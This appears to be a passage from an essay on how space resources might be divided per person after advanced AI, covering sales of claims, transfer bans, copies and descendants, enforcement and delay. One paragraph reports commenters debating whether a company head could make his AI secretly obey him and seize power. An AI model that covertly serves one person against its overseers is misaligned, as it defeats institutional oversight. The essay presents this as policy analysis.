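They might sell anyway, because galaxies are so far away. The nearest large one, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years from here, so its owner would wait at least 2.5 million years for anything to happen there. Suppose she values a benefit next year only 0.001% less than the same benefit now. Over that wait, the discount compounds until Andromeda is worth about one 70-billionth of what it would be worth to her if she could use it now, so almost any offer would tempt her. A ten-year waiting period would not change this calculation, though it would give her time to learn what she owned.

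This also suggests a defence of free sale. The buyers would mostly be people who care about the distant future, and they might look after a galaxy better than people who never think that far ahead. But buyers would also have to be rich, which would exclude many others who care about the distant future.

### Could the rich afford to buy everyone out?

The commenter who described the tickets doubts that a few people could acquire most of them. With billions of tickets for sale at once, all the money on Earth might be enough to buy out only a small minority of holders. The commenter also suggests that many people would want to keep their part of the universe for personal reasons, such as being worshipped there.

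Wealth figures for 2022 allow a rough test. Total wealth was about $450 trillion, and people with more than $1 million held $214 trillion of it. If they spent a tenth of that on claims, they could offer 4 billion people, half of humanity, about $5,300 each. The poorest two-fifths of people own about $700 on average, so many would surely accept an offer worth more than seven times everything they have. If buyers are short of money, the price falls, but this prevents sales only if holders refuse to sell at the lower price.

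In a richer world, the buyers would have more to spend too. The offer's appeal depends on how it compares with what the sellers already own, and $5,300 is about a tenth of average wealth per person. That is a large sum to people who own almost nothing, but a minor one if everyone has close to the average. So the commenter is probably right about a world where the gains from AI have already been shared fairly evenly, and wrong about one like today's.

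Very low prices would also be risky for the buyers. If a few thousand people bought most of the universe for 1% of the Earth's wealth, a later government might well declare the sales unfair and cancel them. Buyers who expected this would offer even less.

### Bans on transfer and later rounds

The critic proposes two remedies, which he or she says could be combined and came from a few minutes' thought. One is to make the claims inalienable, so that owners could not transfer them, even through a thousand-year lease. US law already restricts the transfer of Social Security benefits and most pension rights, and people may not sell themselves into slavery, even willingly. The critic doubts that this would leave the resources unused, since even an uninterested owner could have a star system mined and the output sent home.

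A ban this strict would be hard on people born later. Alaska Natives cannot sell their shares, but they can pass them on to their children. Under the critic's rule, a mother could not give her daughter any of her stars. *AI 2040* also describes a world in which medicine has probably ended ageing, so few people would die and leave an inheritance.

The other remedy is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and let future competitions or civic processes assign each further 1,000 light-years. The first round would be tiny, since only about 10 million stars lie within 1,000 light-years. That is one star for every 800 people, compared with 250 billion stars per person in the whole reachable universe.

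Later rounds need not delay settlers much. A probe needs at least 1,000 years to cross 1,000 light-years, so a round every millennium could divide the next stars before settlers reached the edge of the last round. But the people who settled at that edge would be far closer to the next stars than anyone else, and could simply take them.

### Copies, descendants and the afterborn

Any division per person requires a definition of who counts as a person, and later rounds make this much harder to settle. A commenter on the critic's essay expects people to break the scheme by cloning themselves, or by having children very quickly and shaping them to share their parents' aims, possibly in secret. Another replied that some people were already doing this openly.

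Fast copying would undermine an equal division. If a person could exist as software and the number of copies doubled every month, the copies would outnumber 8 billion other people in 33 months and receive more than half of the next distribution. Each copy would need a computer to run on, so the rich could make the most copies, and equal shares per person would again give the rich more.

Ordinary births would have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a group that makes up 1% of humanity grows 2% a year faster than everyone else. After a century it would be about 7% of the population. After a millennium, in time for the third portion in the supplement's schedule, nearly everyone alive would belong to it.

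Closing the list avoids this, but then almost everyone who ever lives will be afterborn. Even if the population stayed at 8 billion and each person lived for a century, 80 million people would be born every year. After a million years, about one in 10,000 of the people who had lived since the cutoff date would have been on the original list. Among Alaska Natives, descendants became the majority after about half a century. In space, the original holders might still be alive and own everything when their descendants outnumbered them thousands to one.

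The critic suggested some repairs in reply. Clones of a person could count as the same person, and forcing children to share one's aims could count as a violation of the universal rights. A stricter option would be to make anyone who creates a new person, by birth or by copying, provide for them out of their own claim. The table shows what would happen in a later round that gives one new claim to each person, if someone had made nine copies of themselves:

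| Rule | The person and nine copies together get | A child born since the last round gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive counts | 10 claims | 1 claim | Rewards copying and large families |
| Only the original list counts | 1 claim | Nothing, except by gift | Leaves out nearly everyone in the end |
| Copies count as one person | 1 claim | 1 claim | Someone must decide when a copy has become a different person |
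| Creators provide for those they create | 1 claim | Part of the parents' claims | Children of large families start with less |

Counting copies as one person would stop the crudest abuse. But two copies that have lived apart for a thousand years might have less in common than two sisters, so making them share a claim forever would be odd. People could also easily avoid the rule by altering each copy slightly. The rule does nothing about large families either, and a court would struggle to distinguish forcing one's aims on children from raising them in a religion.

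Making creators provide for new people is the most robust of these rules, because nobody could enlarge their family's share by adding members. The drawback is that a child's wealth would depend on the parents' choices, which is the inequality that later rounds are meant to correct. A small guaranteed minimum for every new person, taken from a common reserve, would reduce that inequality but restore some of the incentive to make copies.

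A civic process that awarded stars on a basis other than headcount would avoid the problem, but the division would no longer be equal. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on institutions for new areas of government, including the rights of digital beings. Whoever writes those rights will also decide much of how space is divided.

### Whether the claims would hold

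Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* (January 2026) ridicules the assumption behind these proposals, that property claims will still hold once superintelligence exists. Lermen writes that serious people seem to believe their OpenAI shares will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, and he attributes this to "a huge lack of imagination". Property depends on someone enforcing it, and a superintelligence, or whoever controls one, might have no reason to do so.

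A commenter on *On owning galaxies* replied that existing institutions are harder to overthrow than this suggests. To take over, the head of an AI company would have to conspire with his own alignment team to make the company's AI secretly obey him, and risk prison when he could simply become a trillionaire. Another commenter answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people, and that the head of a company may already have more control than Stalin had over who fills key positions. Precedent can't settle whether existing institutions would survive, and that doubt weakens any plan that asks people to give up something now in exchange for a claim on a star.

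Even with friendly AI, someone would have to protect the claims across enormous distances. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing resources belonging to others. Forethought develops the idea with nightwatchmen that would stay more powerful than anyone else in their star system, enforce a short list of rules and otherwise leave people to govern themselves.

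This would answer the worry about settlers taking the next round's stars, but Forethought describes serious drawbacks. The scheme would need extensive surveillance, a bad set of rules could become permanent, and a flaw shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would stick to their rules. It also suggests that a vote of everyone could add new prohibitions, which brings back the question of how many votes a person with nine copies should have.

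Equal shares per person could also put a great deal of space in the hands of autocrats. China has about 17% of the world's population, so if governments held their citizens' claims, its rulers would get about 17% of the reachable universe. Individual claims would be safer only if citizens could refuse orders about how to use them. A ban on sales would not protect citizens, because a government can control a resource without buying it.

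The commenter who doubted that people would sell was also unconvinced that large parts of the universe should go to the world's Muslims or to religious and secular fanatics. Others replied that the alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values win, that mutual toleration has worked better than most other deals, and that settlers would be unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few hundred years. Another commenter thought AI might make dogmas last, since believers could ask their assistants to keep them faithful and then compete to show their devotion. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to any creed. Excluding people for their beliefs would also give everyone a reason to fight over who decides whom to exclude, and equal claims are supposed to prevent that fight.

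### Delay and temporary rules

It may be better not to divide distant resources yet, because so much is unresolved. Forethought suggests delaying the launch of probes until people have had time to reflect on the rules, and perhaps until technology has nearly stopped advancing, so that they know which dangers to guard against.

Waiting would put very few resources physically out of reach. As the universe expands, galaxies keep moving out of reach, but the reachable region is about 16 billion light-years in radius and shrinks by very roughly one light-year a year. A century's delay would lose well under a millionth of it, which is negligible compared with the harm of a bad permanent division.

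A country that launched probes during the delay could settle the galaxy before the others, and fear of this could start the race that the delay was meant to avoid. Forethought describes how people in such a race might burn up the energy of whole stars to push their probes slightly closer to the speed of light. A moratorium therefore needs monitoring and enforcement, as property rights do, although watching for launches from one solar system is much easier than policing billions of galaxies.

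MacAskill suggests in *How to Make the Future Better* that rules for space could be temporary, or take the form of "if… then" agreements. Countries might agree, for example, that if anyone becomes able to send a probe to another star, then nobody will launch one until they have settled who may claim what. Such a promise is easier to make while no country can launch such a probe and none knows who will be first. Temporary rights would work best inside the solar system, where officials could enforce the end of a thirty-year licence to mine an asteroid. They would work less well in other galaxies, because even a thousand-year lease on a star in Andromeda would expire long before the first probe arrived.

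Even a temporary rule needs some preparation. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that leaders will make these decisions hastily and amid chaos, using whatever ideas are already in circulation. Rules for the solar system are probably the most urgent, since whoever controls its energy will be best placed to decide what happens beyond it. These rules would have to bind the United States in particular, which may no longer be willing to accept limits once it has nearly all of the world's launch capacity.
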